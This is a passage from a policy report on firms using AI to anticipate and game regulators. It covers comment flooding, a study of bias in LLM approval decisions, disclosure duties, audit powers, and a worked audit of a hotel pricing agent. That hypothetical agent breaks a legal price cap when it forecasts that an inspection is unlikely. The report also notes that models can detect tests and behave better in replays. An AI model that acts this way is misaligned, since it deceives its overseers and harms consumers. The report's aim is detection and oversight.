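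AI could help either the industry or the public. In the model, the industry knows exactly how much it must cut to prevent a campaign. A real firm has to guess, and a cautious one might cut nine or ten units to be safe. With a better forecast of when the public and the regulator will act, it could stop at eight. But AI might also make campaigning cheaper. If the campaign in the example cost 10 instead of 30, the industry would have to cut ten units to prevent it. Maxwell and colleagues warn that if campaigning becomes too cheap, firms may stop trying to prevent a rule, and both sides will then pay for a fight. These are inferences from the model and have not been tested with AI forecasts.

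### Twenty thousand emails

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, whereas most items on its agenda attract only a handful of comments. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The consultant who hired CiviClick, Matt Klink, is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility.

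The headline of GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation that revealed the campaign, overstates the evidence. The article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI, and according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using it in this case. Agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders to check that the emails were genuine. Only five replied. Two confirmed sending a message, and three knew nothing about it. These replies raise suspicion but are too few to estimate how many of the emails were false.

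It is also hard to tell whether the emails changed the vote. Klink said in a sponsored article that they made a "massive difference", but he had a commercial reason to say so. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. After the vote, the board sent the proposals back to a committee, and the agency began considering a secure portal for comments. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and another one, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). ("Astroturf" means fake grassroots support.)

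A similar dispute arose in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the air regulator plans to phase out gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026), published by the campaigning news site DeSmog, reports that at least 85 letters raising concerns about the plan came from a software company that uses AI. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. The agency's staff took note of the opposition and recommended a one-year delay. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, but neither has said what the money was for.

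Campaigns can flood an agency without AI, and the false comments may not all come from one side. In October 2026 New Mexico's attorney general released an analysis of 17,419 comments on an air permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments* that about 60% were copies of the same letter in favour. Some residents said canvassers for the project had used their names without permission. Another 4,700 comments, most of them against the permit, came from just 17 internet addresses. The attorney general did not say who was responsible or that anyone had used AI. The state's environment department had changed its comment portal in August, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026). The department agreed to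 preserve its records, and the attorney general also asked it to set the suspicious comments aside.

Until recently, anyone could inflate the comment count on Regulations.gov, the US government's main website for public comments. The form asked how many people a comment represented and accepted any number up to 999,999. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe a test in which they raised the count for one proposal from 310 to more than a million. The government removed the question in September 2026.

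### What agencies take from comments

In theory, a large number of comments should not sway a federal agency. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that American law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The law gives more weight to the substance of each distinct argument. Volume probably matters more to a local board with elected members. A firm that wants to influence a federal rule would do better to predict which arguments the agency will accept than to submit many comments.

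A firm's AI system would have plenty of data on how agencies respond to comments. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 federal agencies, then used language models to match comments to the parts of a rule they discussed. Where an agency had changed part of a proposal, 10.8% of the matched comments contained wording that appeared in the final rule, compared with 26% where it had added something new. People who checked a sample of these matches agreed with 80% of them.

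Some of the wording may have come from elsewhere, since officials can reach the same idea independently or hear it in a meeting. The percentages also leave out comments on parts of a proposal that the agency kept unchanged. Even so, a firm could use such records to learn which arguments an agency has tended to adopt, much as patent attorneys learn which wording leads to a lenient examiner.

Spangher and colleagues also asked language models to comment on 558 proposed rules and compared their comments with those people had written. Only 18–30% of the models' points matched one that a person had made. The models' comments were also much milder. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini opposed a proposal in 5% of its points, compared with 30% for people. Where models and people addressed the same issue, most models agreed most with government bodies or industry and least with labour unions. Newer models may do better,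 but an agency that used models like these to predict public reaction would underestimate the opposition.

### Writing for the regulator's software

Regulators mostly use AI to sort, search and summarise. At least seven US federal agencies report using it to help analyse public comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. The FDA gave its staff a language-model assistant called Elsa in June 2025, and said it was helping them review plans for clinical trials and identify sites to inspect. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, said in 2024 that it used automated tools to find and sort possible scam websites. Patent examiners have an AI search tool. Some economists want central banks to build systems that could intervene in a crisis. In the uses agencies have described so far, an official still makes the final decision, but software can influence which documents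 the official reads and what they notice.

US agencies are also experimenting with AI in writing rules. Former officials warn that courts may overturn rules made this way, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). If they are right, a firm that dislikes such a rule has another ground for challenging it.

An agency that wants its software to be consistent might show it similar past cases alongside the written policy. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that this can have strange effects. The researchers gave seven language models 65 requests that were close calls under nine real policies. Most were for refunds or repairs, though one policy covered relief from penalties imposed by the US tax authority. With each request, the models saw three invented past cases that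 were nearly identical to it.

In one test, changing only the recorded decisions on the past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the study's main model, by 39 percentage points. Telling the model that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria reduced the effect to 22 points. Three of the other six models also followed the recorded decisions, but the largest models from Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

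In another test, the researchers removed the recorded decisions and changed the facts of the past cases. One request came from a guest whose rented flat ran out of hot water after ten minutes. DeepSeek always approved a refund when the past cases were obviously weaker, such as a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side, and always refused when they were obviously stronger, such as a flat with no water at all. All six Claude and GPT models also approved fewer requests on average when shown the stronger cases, by 13 to 41 percentage points. A model may be using the stronger cases to see what a request lacks, or it may be raising its standard after seeing them. Either way, the result can depend on which cases the software retrieves.

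Yao and colleagues did not test a regulator's system. They chose requests that could easily go either way, so their results would matter most for borderline applications. A company that files often would supply many of the past cases in an agency's records, so it might influence later decisions without trying to.

### Rehearsing on the same model

Some regulators may use the same commercial models as the firms they regulate. According to press reports in 2025, the FDA's AI tool, Elsa, ran on Anthropic's Claude, which drug companies can also buy. A company could then test a filing as often as it liked on software close to the agency's own, which it can't do with an official.

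This would be harmless if the firm only fixed gaps and unclear sentences before filing. The danger comes from the software's mistakes. Suppose it wrongly clears one in ten versions of a weak application. A firm that writes one version has a 10% chance of getting it through. If the firm can test ten versions first, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. The real figure would probably be lower, because versions of the same weak application tend to fail for the same reasons. But the agency would see only the version that passed, and its staff might trust the software more than they should.

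A firm with the same model as an agency still doesn't have the same system, because the agency adds its own instructions, confidential documents and past cases. The study by Yao and colleagues suggests that these additions can matter a great deal, since the same model gave opposite answers to the same request when given different cases. The results also varied between models from the same company, so a firm's rehearsals could become misleading whenever the agency changed models. A firm that has dealt with the agency for years could probably build a closer copy, because its files contain many of the agency's past decisions.

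### Do these tactics amount to capture?

A regulator is captured when it regularly serves firms at the public's expense, so a firm that gets its way once hasn't captured its regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that capture is the norm. In his view, industries seek out regulation and it operates mainly for their benefit, partly because a few firms with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers.

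Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. They require evidence of which policy would serve the public interest, evidence that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and evidence that the industry's deliberate efforts helped cause the move. Without the first, any decision a company likes could look like capture, including a correct one.

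Voluntary clean-ups don't fit the definition of capture well, because the regulator may never act and the public may gain. In the model-release simulation, the regulator still pursues fairness. If a firm could repeatedly steer a regulator this way, the regulator would regularly favour it, but nobody has shown that this is possible outside a simulation. The California campaigns were clearly attempts to influence policy, but each concerned a single set of rules, and nobody has established how much the emails mattered. If people sent them under false names, "fraud" would be more accurate than "capture".

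Screening software is the hardest case to classify. If an agency's AI regularly let weak applications through because firms had tested drafts on the same model, the agency would be serving those firms at the public's expense, even though no official intended it. That would meet the ordinary definition of capture, but it would meet Carpenter and Moss's standard only if the firms had set out to exploit the software, not if they had just used it to tidy up their filings.

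The existing evidence on capture concerns lobbying more than AI. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. This shows unequal influence, though businesses may sometimes have had the better arguments.

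Spangher and colleagues think their data support a related theory, legal scholar Wendy Wagner's "information capture", in which well-funded groups dominate by writing in the technical and legal terms that agencies have to address. Industry framed 63% of its points in economic terms and law firms framed 67% of theirs in legal terms, while individuals' points were spread across many subjects. But these figures describe how each group argues, not whether agencies favour that group. A more direct test would compare how often agencies adopt equally good arguments from different groups.

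To find out whether AI leads to capture, researchers would need something similar for applications. Independent experts could judge a sample of filings from before and after an agency adopted its software, without knowing who sent them. If weak filings from firms that rehearse on AI became more likely to succeed, and the public suffered as a result, it would be reasonable to call that capture.

### Large firms or everyone?

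AI might weaken large firms' advantage by helping other people take part in public consultations. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) observes that organisations with money and experience dominate these consultations, and proposes that agencies offer AI tools to everyone else. The tools would explain a proposal in plain language, find the parts that affect a person and help them put their concerns in terms the agency has to address. In the pollution model, easier campaigning would lead firms to do more voluntarily.

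Tests by Spangher and colleagues give some reason for doubt, because language models wrote comments that sounded real but lacked specific details. Personal experience made up 5.8% of the points in human comments but only 0.8% of the points in GPT-5 mini's. A nurse or a farmer who lets a model write the whole comment may leave out the personal experience that the agency could not have learned about from a company's lawyers. A tool that asked about the person's experience and helped organise the answers would probably work better.

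Large firms will also keep some advantages that cheap AI can't copy, including their old correspondence with regulators, the money to test many versions of a filing, and staff who can tell when the software is wrong. AI is therefore likely to narrow the gap between large and small firms where the main obstacle is the cost of writing a competent comment or application, and to widen it where success depends on private records of how a regulator has behaved.

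## What could disclosure duties and audit rights reveal?

When a firm uses AI to test drafts of a filing, the agency that receives the final version doesn't see the discarded drafts or the forecasts that shaped it. Disclosure duties and audit rights could give the agency more information. A disclosure duty requires a firm to tell a regulator something before the regulator asks. An audit right lets a regulator or an independent auditor inspect a firm's systems and records.

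No disclosure duty appears to specifically cover firms' predictions about regulators. But governments have long required firms to report some kinds of conduct that can be used to game rules, and five of these duties are useful precedents.

| Duty | Who reports | What they report | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK tax schemes (DOTAS) | Usually the promoter who designs or sells the scheme | How the scheme works, and later who bought it | Within 5 days of a trigger, such as first marketing it, or 30 days after use for in-house schemes |
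| EU cross-border tax arrangements (DAC6) | Usually the adviser | Arrangements with certain warning signs | Within 30 days |
| US reportable transactions | Both the taxpayer and the adviser | The transaction and its expected tax benefits | The taxpayer with its tax return, the adviser after the end of the quarter |
| US emission-control software | The carmaker | Features that adjust the emission controls, and the reasons for them | Before the model goes on sale |
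| EU trading algorithms | The investment firm | That it trades by algorithm, and details of its strategies | The first at the outset, the details on request |

### Twenty years of reporting tax schemes

The UK's Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) rules date from 2004. Tax avoidance is legal, and HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, defines it as using tax law to get an advantage "that Parliament never intended". This is close to the definition of gaming, so DOTAS shows what happens when firms have to report gaming in advance.

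According to HMRC's *Disclosure of tax avoidance schemes*, a promoter must report a scheme if it might give someone a tax advantage, the advantage is one of its main benefits, and the scheme fits a "hallmark", a warning sign listed in the regulations. One hallmark is that a promoter could charge a premium fee for the scheme. HMRC then gives the scheme a number, which the promoter passes to clients, who put it on their tax returns. Disclosure doesn't change anyone's tax bill, but Parliament can respond by closing the loophole, sometimes retrospectively.

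The most thorough assessment, *Tax avoidance* (2012), is now old. It was published by the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government departments, and it credits DOTAS with helping HMRC to close loopholes faster. Since 2004, HMRC had initiated 93 changes to tax law to reduce avoidance. But promoters kept selling variations on the old schemes, much as the trained model in SocioHack reworded old tricks to get past each patch. Promoters had disclosed more than 100 new schemes in each of the previous four years, and the NAO found no evidence that people were using such schemes less. The large accountancy firms had become less active, according to the tax experts it consulted, and small specialists sold most of the schemes.

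DOTAS was least effective against promoters determined to hide their schemes. Between September 2007 and the NAO's report, HMRC opened 365 enquiries into suspected failures to disclose. It concluded in most cases that there had been no failure, and imposed 11 penalties of £5,000 each. A promoter could avoid a penalty by producing a lawyer's opinion that the scheme didn't need disclosing, which counted as a "reasonable excuse". HMRC had never estimated how many schemes went undisclosed.

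Later figures are hard to interpret. International Tax Review's *Number of UK tax planning schemes drops to record low* reports that promoters disclosed fewer schemes in the year to September 2013 than in any year since DOTAS began. Promoters may have been selling fewer schemes or hiding more of them. HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2020 to 2021)* puts the tax lost to marketed schemes at about £0.4 billion in 2020–21. HMRC's estimate of £5 billion for 2010–11 covered all avoidance, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

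According to HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2019 to 2020)*, the number of people found using such schemes rose in 2017–18 mainly because HMRC had begun to search payroll data systematically for schemes that promoters had kept hidden. A duty to disclose seems to need a similar check against records that the firm has to produce for some other reason.

Enforcement has become tougher since the NAO's report. HMRC can now give a number to a scheme that it only suspects should have been disclosed. It publicised a £1 million fine for Hyrax, which had failed to disclose a scheme that routed people's pay through an offshore trust. However, TaxWatch's *Is HMRC fighting the right fight on avoidance schemes?* (2024) found signs that no promoter had been prosecuted in five years, and described one £1 million penalty as unlikely ever to be paid. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority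 Issues Guidance on Avoidance Scheme Penalties* (2026) reports that HMRC has been able to impose disclosure penalties itself since 18 March 2026, instead of having to ask a tribunal. The same legislation bans the promotion of marketed schemes that have no realistic prospect of success, according to LexisNexis' *Disclosure of tax avoidance schemes*. It's too early to see the effect of either measure.

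The EU's version, DAC6, is a 2018 directive under which national tax authorities share the reports they receive on cross-border arrangements. The UK replaced its DAC6 rules with narrower international ones for arrangements from 28 March 2023, according to LexisNexis. The American rules require both the adviser and the taxpayer to report, so the IRS can check one report against the other. They also let the agency list specific transactions that people must report. In 2022 a federal appeals court set aside one of these listings because the IRS had not consulted the public first. The agency has since relisted some transactions through full regulations, which take longer. Good evidence is hard to find on how much avoidance either regime has prevented.

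### Engines and trading algorithms

Carmakers must tell the US EPA about any feature that adjusts a car's emission controls according to conditions such as speed or temperature. The EU introduced a similar duty in 2016. Volkswagen concealed its test-recognising software for years despite the US duty. The company's paperwork didn't reveal the software, but independent researchers noticed that the cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory.

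Still, the disclosure duty made later cases easier to bring. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA tested other diesel cars in new ways, and in January 2017 it accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose at least eight pieces of software in about 104,000 vehicles. The agency could act on the missing disclosure before it had worked out what all of the software was for or whether it was illegal in itself. A duty to disclose forecasts of inspections would similarly help a regulator that suspected a firm of timing its conduct around them, because it is easier to prove that a firm failed to disclose a forecast than to prove why it acted when it did.

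Under EU market rules that took effect in 2018, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must notify its national regulator. The regulator can then ask for a description of the firm's strategies, its trading limits, its risk controls and the tests it has run. High-frequency traders must also keep a time-stamped record of every order, including cancelled ones. If an algorithm learns, the firm may not be able to describe before trading starts what it will later do. The order records don't have this problem, since they show what the algorithm did. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much market abuse the descriptions have prevented.

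### What would a firm report about its forecasts?

A disclosure duty aimed at firms' efforts to anticipate regulators would have to cover the AI system's objective, the data it uses about the regulator, its forecasts of enforcement, and the decisions based on those forecasts.

The system's objective matters because it shows whether the firm treats fines as a business cost. Suppose a company tells one pricing system to maximise profit while keeping every price under a legal cap, and another to maximise profit minus expected fines. The second system will break the cap whenever the predicted extra profit exceeds the expected fine. For a system trained by reinforcement learning, the report would also have to describe the training. If the simulator fined only one violation in ten, the system may have learned to break the rule when the profit outweighs that risk, even though its instructions contain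 no forecast of enforcement.

Data about the regulator could include inspection dates, old correspondence, sightings of inspectors and the records of individual officials. Some governments already regard officials' records as sensitive. In 2019, for example, France made it a crime to use judges' names to analyse or predict how they decide cases.

The firm's forecasts would probably be the most useful disclosure to a regulator, because they would show how predictable the regulator is. In the earlier inspection model, the harm depended on how accurate the firm's forecaster was, which a regulator can't judge without seeing any forecasts. The regulator could check this quickly by comparing a sample of forecasts with the real inspection dates.

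The IRS already collects something close to a forecast. Since 2010 large companies have had to file a form called Schedule UTP, listing tax positions they think might not survive a challenge. A company must list a position if it has set money aside in its accounts in case it loses, or would have if it didn't expect to fight the case in court. The company must describe the position briefly but doesn't have to reveal how much it set aside.

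In a 2017 paper based on confidential tax returns, the accounting researcher Erin Towery found that companies reported smaller reserves for uncertain tax positions after the form was introduced, but did not claim fewer tax benefits. Some had apparently kept their tax positions and changed their accounts to avoid having to report them. A duty to report written forecasts could have the same effect. Firms might stop writing forecasts down, or leave the forecasting to an agent that acts on its expectations without stating them.

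This is a good reason to make the duty depend on what a system does as well as on what it records. The duty could apply when a firm would act differently if it were certain of an inspection. A drug company that predicts a reviewer's questions would still want to answer them if it knew the reviewer would ask, so it would have nothing to report. A restaurant that cleans its kitchen only when its software expects an inspector would have to report. The test works less well for decisions that regulators always make. Every patent application gets an examiner, so the test for steering would have to be whether the attorney would choose the same wording if all examiners were equally strict.

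### Legal privilege

Many firms would ask their lawyers to run the forecasts, and then argue that legal privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential, protects the results. Under DOTAS, if privilege prevents a lawyer who promotes a scheme from telling HMRC about it, the lawyer's client has to do so. The EU's DAC6 instead made lawyers who relied on privilege notify the other advisers involved. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement for lawyers, because the notice would reveal that the client had consulted them.

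American courts have already considered whether a company can keep an enforcement forecast secret. Textron, a maker of aircraft and other industrial products, had spreadsheets estimating its percentage chances in possible disputes with the IRS. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled, by three votes to two, that the protection for documents prepared for litigation did not cover the spreadsheets, because Textron needed them for its accounts. Another appeals court was more protective of similar material the next year. On the first court's reasoning, a forecast that software produces every night to set prices would be hard to protect, because the firm uses it to run the business. The protection is meant for documents much more like a lawyer's memo about one pending case.

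American banking law offers a compromise by letting a bank give privileged documents to its supervisor without losing the right to withhold them from everyone else. Firms in other industries often fear private lawsuits as much as the regulator, so they might object less to disclosure if they had the same protection.

### Trade secrets and too many reports

A firm may have spent heavily on its forecasting system, and a rival could learn a lot from a description of it. Regulators routinely handle such secrets. EU carmakers' detailed descriptions of their emission software are confidential, and the EU's AI law obliges officials to protect source code and business secrets. A forecasting system is an unusual secret, though, because part of its value comes from the regulator not knowing about it. A firm could reasonably ask an agency not to publish its method for predicting inspections, since other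 firms would copy it, but it has a much weaker case for keeping the method from the agency itself.

A disclosure duty can also fail because it produces too many reports. Suppose 10,000 firms use software to forecast a regulator, and 200 of them use it to game or break the rules. If all 10,000 must report and the agency can study only 500 reports a year, a random selection will include about ten of the 200. If a narrower duty produces 1,000 reports, including 150 from the 200, a random selection of 500 will include about 75. The agency would receive no reports from the other 50, but it would still find many more of the 200 than under the broader duty. An agency could use AI to read all the reports, but firms could test their reports on similar software before filing them.

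Firms tend to over-report when they face penalties for silence but none for wasting the agency's time. Banks send the US authorities millions of reports of suspicious activity a year, and the economist Előd Takáts has argued that large fines for missing a case make these reports less informative. HMRC's guidance says the law has no provision for disclosing a scheme as a precaution, but a firm that is unsure has little else it can do. According to a 2017 article in Tax Journal, taxpayers could not get HMRC to confirm in advance whether a hallmark applied.

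Hallmarks are meant to separate gaming from ordinary advice without examining anyone's intent. *Section 7*, part of a UK government account of schemes that disguise people's pay, explains that they are generally hypothetical tests, such as whether a promoter could charge a premium fee or what an informed observer would conclude. Some also test for secrecy. The secrecy test would transfer well to forecasts, because a company that adjusts its conduct to an inspector's schedule has a strong reason to hide it, while one that rehearses a drug reviewer's questions has no particular reason to keep that from the reviewer.

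But a fixed list encourages firms to design schemes that fall outside it. HMRC's *AHP3400*, an internal manual, tells staff that they may find avoidance that has "quite correctly" not been disclosed, because it fits no hallmark. There are also disputes over what the list covers. In 2026 Property118, which had sold a tax scheme to landlords, won a tribunal case against HMRC's conclusion that it should have disclosed the scheme.

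### Powers to inspect AI systems in Europe

If a firm leaves something out of its report, the regulator needs a way to look for itself. Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities can obtain the technical documentation for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and the data used to train and test them. They can demand the source code only if they need it to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after other tests and documents have proved insufficient.

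These powers are limited because most software that forecasts regulators isn't on the high-risk list. The list includes the pricing of life and health insurance, but a patent-drafting tool, a hotel's pricing agent and a bank's treasury system would all normally fall outside it. The high-risk requirements may also be delayed. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for most uses on the list and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, an authority in December 2026 would have no binding high-risk requirements to check a system's code against.

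The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind popular chatbots. The Commission's AI Office can request documents from their developers, evaluate the models itself, and request access to them through a software interface or to their source code. The original Act let the Commission fine these developers from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer usually doesn't know that a customer is using its model to help forecast inspections. The evidence is in the customer's records and its instructions to the model, which these powers don't directly cover.

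The Digital Services Act gives the Commission broader access to a smaller group of companies, namely online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must explain how their algorithms work if the Commission asks. The Commission can also order access to their databases, and its officials can examine their algorithms and data handling during inspections. These powers have applied in full since early 2024. In January 2025 the Commission told the social network X to hand over internal documents about its recommendation system, preserve records of future changes and give officials access to some of its technical interfaces. An investigator would need this kind of order to examine a firm's forecasts, but the Commission can issue one only to enforce the Act.

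The same law makes these companies pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors have a reason to be lenient when their clients choose and pay them, and an earlier experiment in Gujarat by Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues shows how large this effect can be. Under the usual system, plants hired their own environmental auditors, who reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particle pollution. Independent checks found that 59% did. The researchers then assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most, but any auditor of firms' AI could work on the same terms.

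### Records for prosecutors

The United States has no equivalent general law on access to AI systems. But in a memo on 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI did and of the instructions, decisions and warnings around it. The memo applies to companies that develop, deploy or use AI, and uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as a presidential order in September directed (Department of Justice, 2026). *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026) describes the memo in detail.

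The memo creates neither a disclosure duty nor an audit right. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department doesn't intend to act as a "general regulator" of AI, and the memo doesn't require any particular method of keeping records. It matters once a company is under investigation, because prosecutors consider the quality of the company's controls when they decide whether to bring charges. An earlier version of the guidance already included some of this. Jenner's *Key Insights from DOJ's September 2024 Update* describes questions about how a company monitors and tests its AI and makes sure that people use it only for its intended purposes. The new memo puts more emphasis on reconstructing events afterwards.

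One of Blanche's examples is zero data retention, an arrangement in which the supplier of an AI model doesn't store the customer's questions or the model's answers. Companies often choose it to protect privacy. But if an agent asks an outside model each night how likely an inspection is, and neither side keeps the forecast, an investigator will later find only the prices the agent set. Prosecutors are now to ask whether choosing zero data retention was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. They may also ask whether independent staff could rebuild an agent's actions across several systems and suppliers. Robinson notes that it isn't yet clear how prosecutors will treat companies that delete data because of privacy laws.

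The memo does not change criminal law. A company doesn't commit a crime just because its AI behaved unexpectedly, and it can't escape liability by delegating a task to AI. For most offences, prosecutors must still show that a responsible person knew what was happening or, for some offences, deliberately avoided finding out. Telling an AI agent to "follow the law" is not enough to show that the company's controls were effective.

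A stored forecast could therefore hurt the company that stored it. If a manager reads that tonight's chance of an inspection is 2% and approves an illegal price, the record is evidence of what the manager knew. Deleting forecasts removes that evidence, but the company may then lose credit for good compliance. Prosecutors can also give a company credit for detecting a problem early, fixing it and reporting it, so an honest company has a reason to keep the records. Companies with more to hide may well decide that deleting them is safer. Nobody can yet say how much weight prosecutors will give to missing records.

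The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also holds companies responsible for what their AI does. "The fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance," Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said in October 2026. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that the ICO had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about agents that bypassed protections or used unauthorised channels. The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence.

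The ICO can order a company to hand over information or let officials inspect its systems, but only to enforce data protection law. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) describes the ICO's warning as one about personal data. A forecast of when an agency will inspect a factory contains no personal data, but a profile of how a named examiner tends to decide probably does, so the ICO might be able to investigate some of the patent tools.

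### Auditing a pricing agent

Suppose a hotel chain uses an AI agent to set its room prices. After a natural disaster, the law bars hotels from raising prices by more than 10%, and a consumer agency checks some hotels each night. The agent receives a forecast of how likely the agency is to check each hotel. An auditor with full access wants to know whether the agent exceeds the cap when the forecast chance of a check is low. The figures that follow are invented.

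The auditor would start with the logs, which should contain the agent's instructions, the forecast it received, the price it set, the version of the model it used and any change a person made. If the forecast for a hotel arrived at 5.00 pm and the agent broke the cap at 5.01, the auditor knows that the agent had the forecast when it set the price. The logs can't prove that the forecast affected the price, because the agent might have charged the same amount without it. If the agent writes out its reasoning, the auditor can use that as a lead, but a model's stated reasons are not always its real ones.

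Logs can also be incomplete. The auditor could compare them with records that the hotel can't easily change, such as customers' card payments and the bills from the model's supplier. If the supplier billed for 10,000 requests but the logs contain only 7,000, the hotel would need to explain the difference.

The auditor then has the agent make 1,000 recorded decisions again, one for each hotel on each night, changing only the forecast. The original forecast gave a 2% chance of a check in 800 of these decisions and a 17% chance in the other 200, for an average of 5%. The table shows how often the agent broke the cap.

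| Forecast the agent received | Low-risk nights (800) | High-risk nights (200) | All nights (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original one | 160 | 2 | 162 |
| 5% every night | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Certain inspection every night | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Write $f_i$ for the original forecast in decision $i$, $\bar f$ for the average forecast, and $y_i$ for the result, which is 1 if the agent breaks the cap and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of the forecast is then

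$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i(f_i)-y_i(\bar f)\bigr],$$

which here is (162 − 60)/1,000, or 10.2 percentage points. The last row of the table is informative too. The agent almost never breaks the cap when it is sure of a check, so it is capable of obeying the rule, and only about three of the 162 violations look like ordinary mistakes. The auditor should first repeat the original decisions several times, because an agent built on a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the number of violations varied by 50 from one run to the next without any change in the forecast, a difference of 102 would mean much less.

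Of the three steps, this one gives the best evidence that the forecast changed the agent's behaviour, but it has gaps. The agent may be able to work out the chance of a check from other data, such as the day of the week or the hotel's distance from the agency's office. Removing the forecast would then change little, and the auditor could wrongly clear the agent. The auditor could remove those data as well, but they may have legitimate uses in pricing. If the chain has since replaced the model, or the supplier has withdrawn it, the auditor will be testing a different agent. AI models increasingly show signs of detecting tests, so the agent might behave better in the replay than it did in business. Even a clear result wouldn't prove that anyone at the chain knew what the agent was doing.

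Finally, the auditor compares what the hotels charged on nights with and without a check. The same method showed that air in the United States was cleaner on monitored days. Suppose there were 10,000 hotel-nights, the forecasts were accurate, and the agent behaved as it did in the first row of the table. The agency would have made 500 checks and found violations in about 7% of them. On the 9,500 unchecked nights, the hotels would have broken the cap about 17% of the time.

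A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, although the evidence is weaker than 10,000 separate cases would provide, because nights at the same hotel during the same emergency are not independent. With only 20 checks, the auditor would expect one or two violations, compared with the three or four implied by the unchecked rate, and could conclude nothing from the difference. Inspectors may also work mostly on weekdays, when hotels are emptier and prices lower, in which case checked nights would show fewer violations even if the agent ignored the forecast. The auditor should therefore compare checked and unchecked nights at the same hotels, on the same days of the week, with similar numbers of guests. Even this comparison would miss a chain that broke the cap equally often every night.

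Combining the logs with this comparison gives a sharper test. If the agent relies on the forecast, the gap should disappear among nights with the same forecast. On nights when the agent forecast a 2% chance of a check, it would break the cap 20% of the time whether or not an inspector came. If a gap remains, the hotels are being warned some other way, perhaps by a receptionist who recognises the inspector and phones the manager.

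The consumer agency can make the basic comparison without access to the agent. It has its own record of where inspectors went, and it can get past prices from customers' receipts or booking sites. An unexplained gap would give it a good reason to ask for logs.

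## Which rules and inspections still work against firms that foresee them?

Disclosure duties and audits help a regulator discover that a firm has been acting on forecasts. Regulators can also choose rules and inspections that stay more effective when firms foresee them. Existing laws include several, such as random audits and general bans on avoidance, but each has drawbacks, which often affect honest firms too.

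### A simulated market of learning firms

The most direct comparison comes from *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, a simulation that Xufeng He of the Permitfolio Regulation Research Institute published in June 2026. It concerns machine-readable rules, which a government writes as code that a computer can apply. These rules let firms check their compliance automatically and help officials treat similar cases alike, but a firm's software can also use the code to find exactly what the firm can do without breaking the rules.

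Each simulated market has 80 firms and runs for 240 periods. The firms choose among seven strategies, from exceeding the legal standard to openly breaking the rule. They use reinforcement learning to find out which strategies are profitable, and they also copy profitable rivals. Xufeng He ran five regulatory regimes 30 times each, using the same 30 sets of random numbers for every regime so that none would benefit from luck.

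The main measure is the share of firms just inside the legal limit. Write $\theta$ for the limit, $r_i$ for the risk that firm $i$ actually creates, and $N$ for the number of firms. The share is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{0 \le \theta - r_i \le \epsilon\},$$

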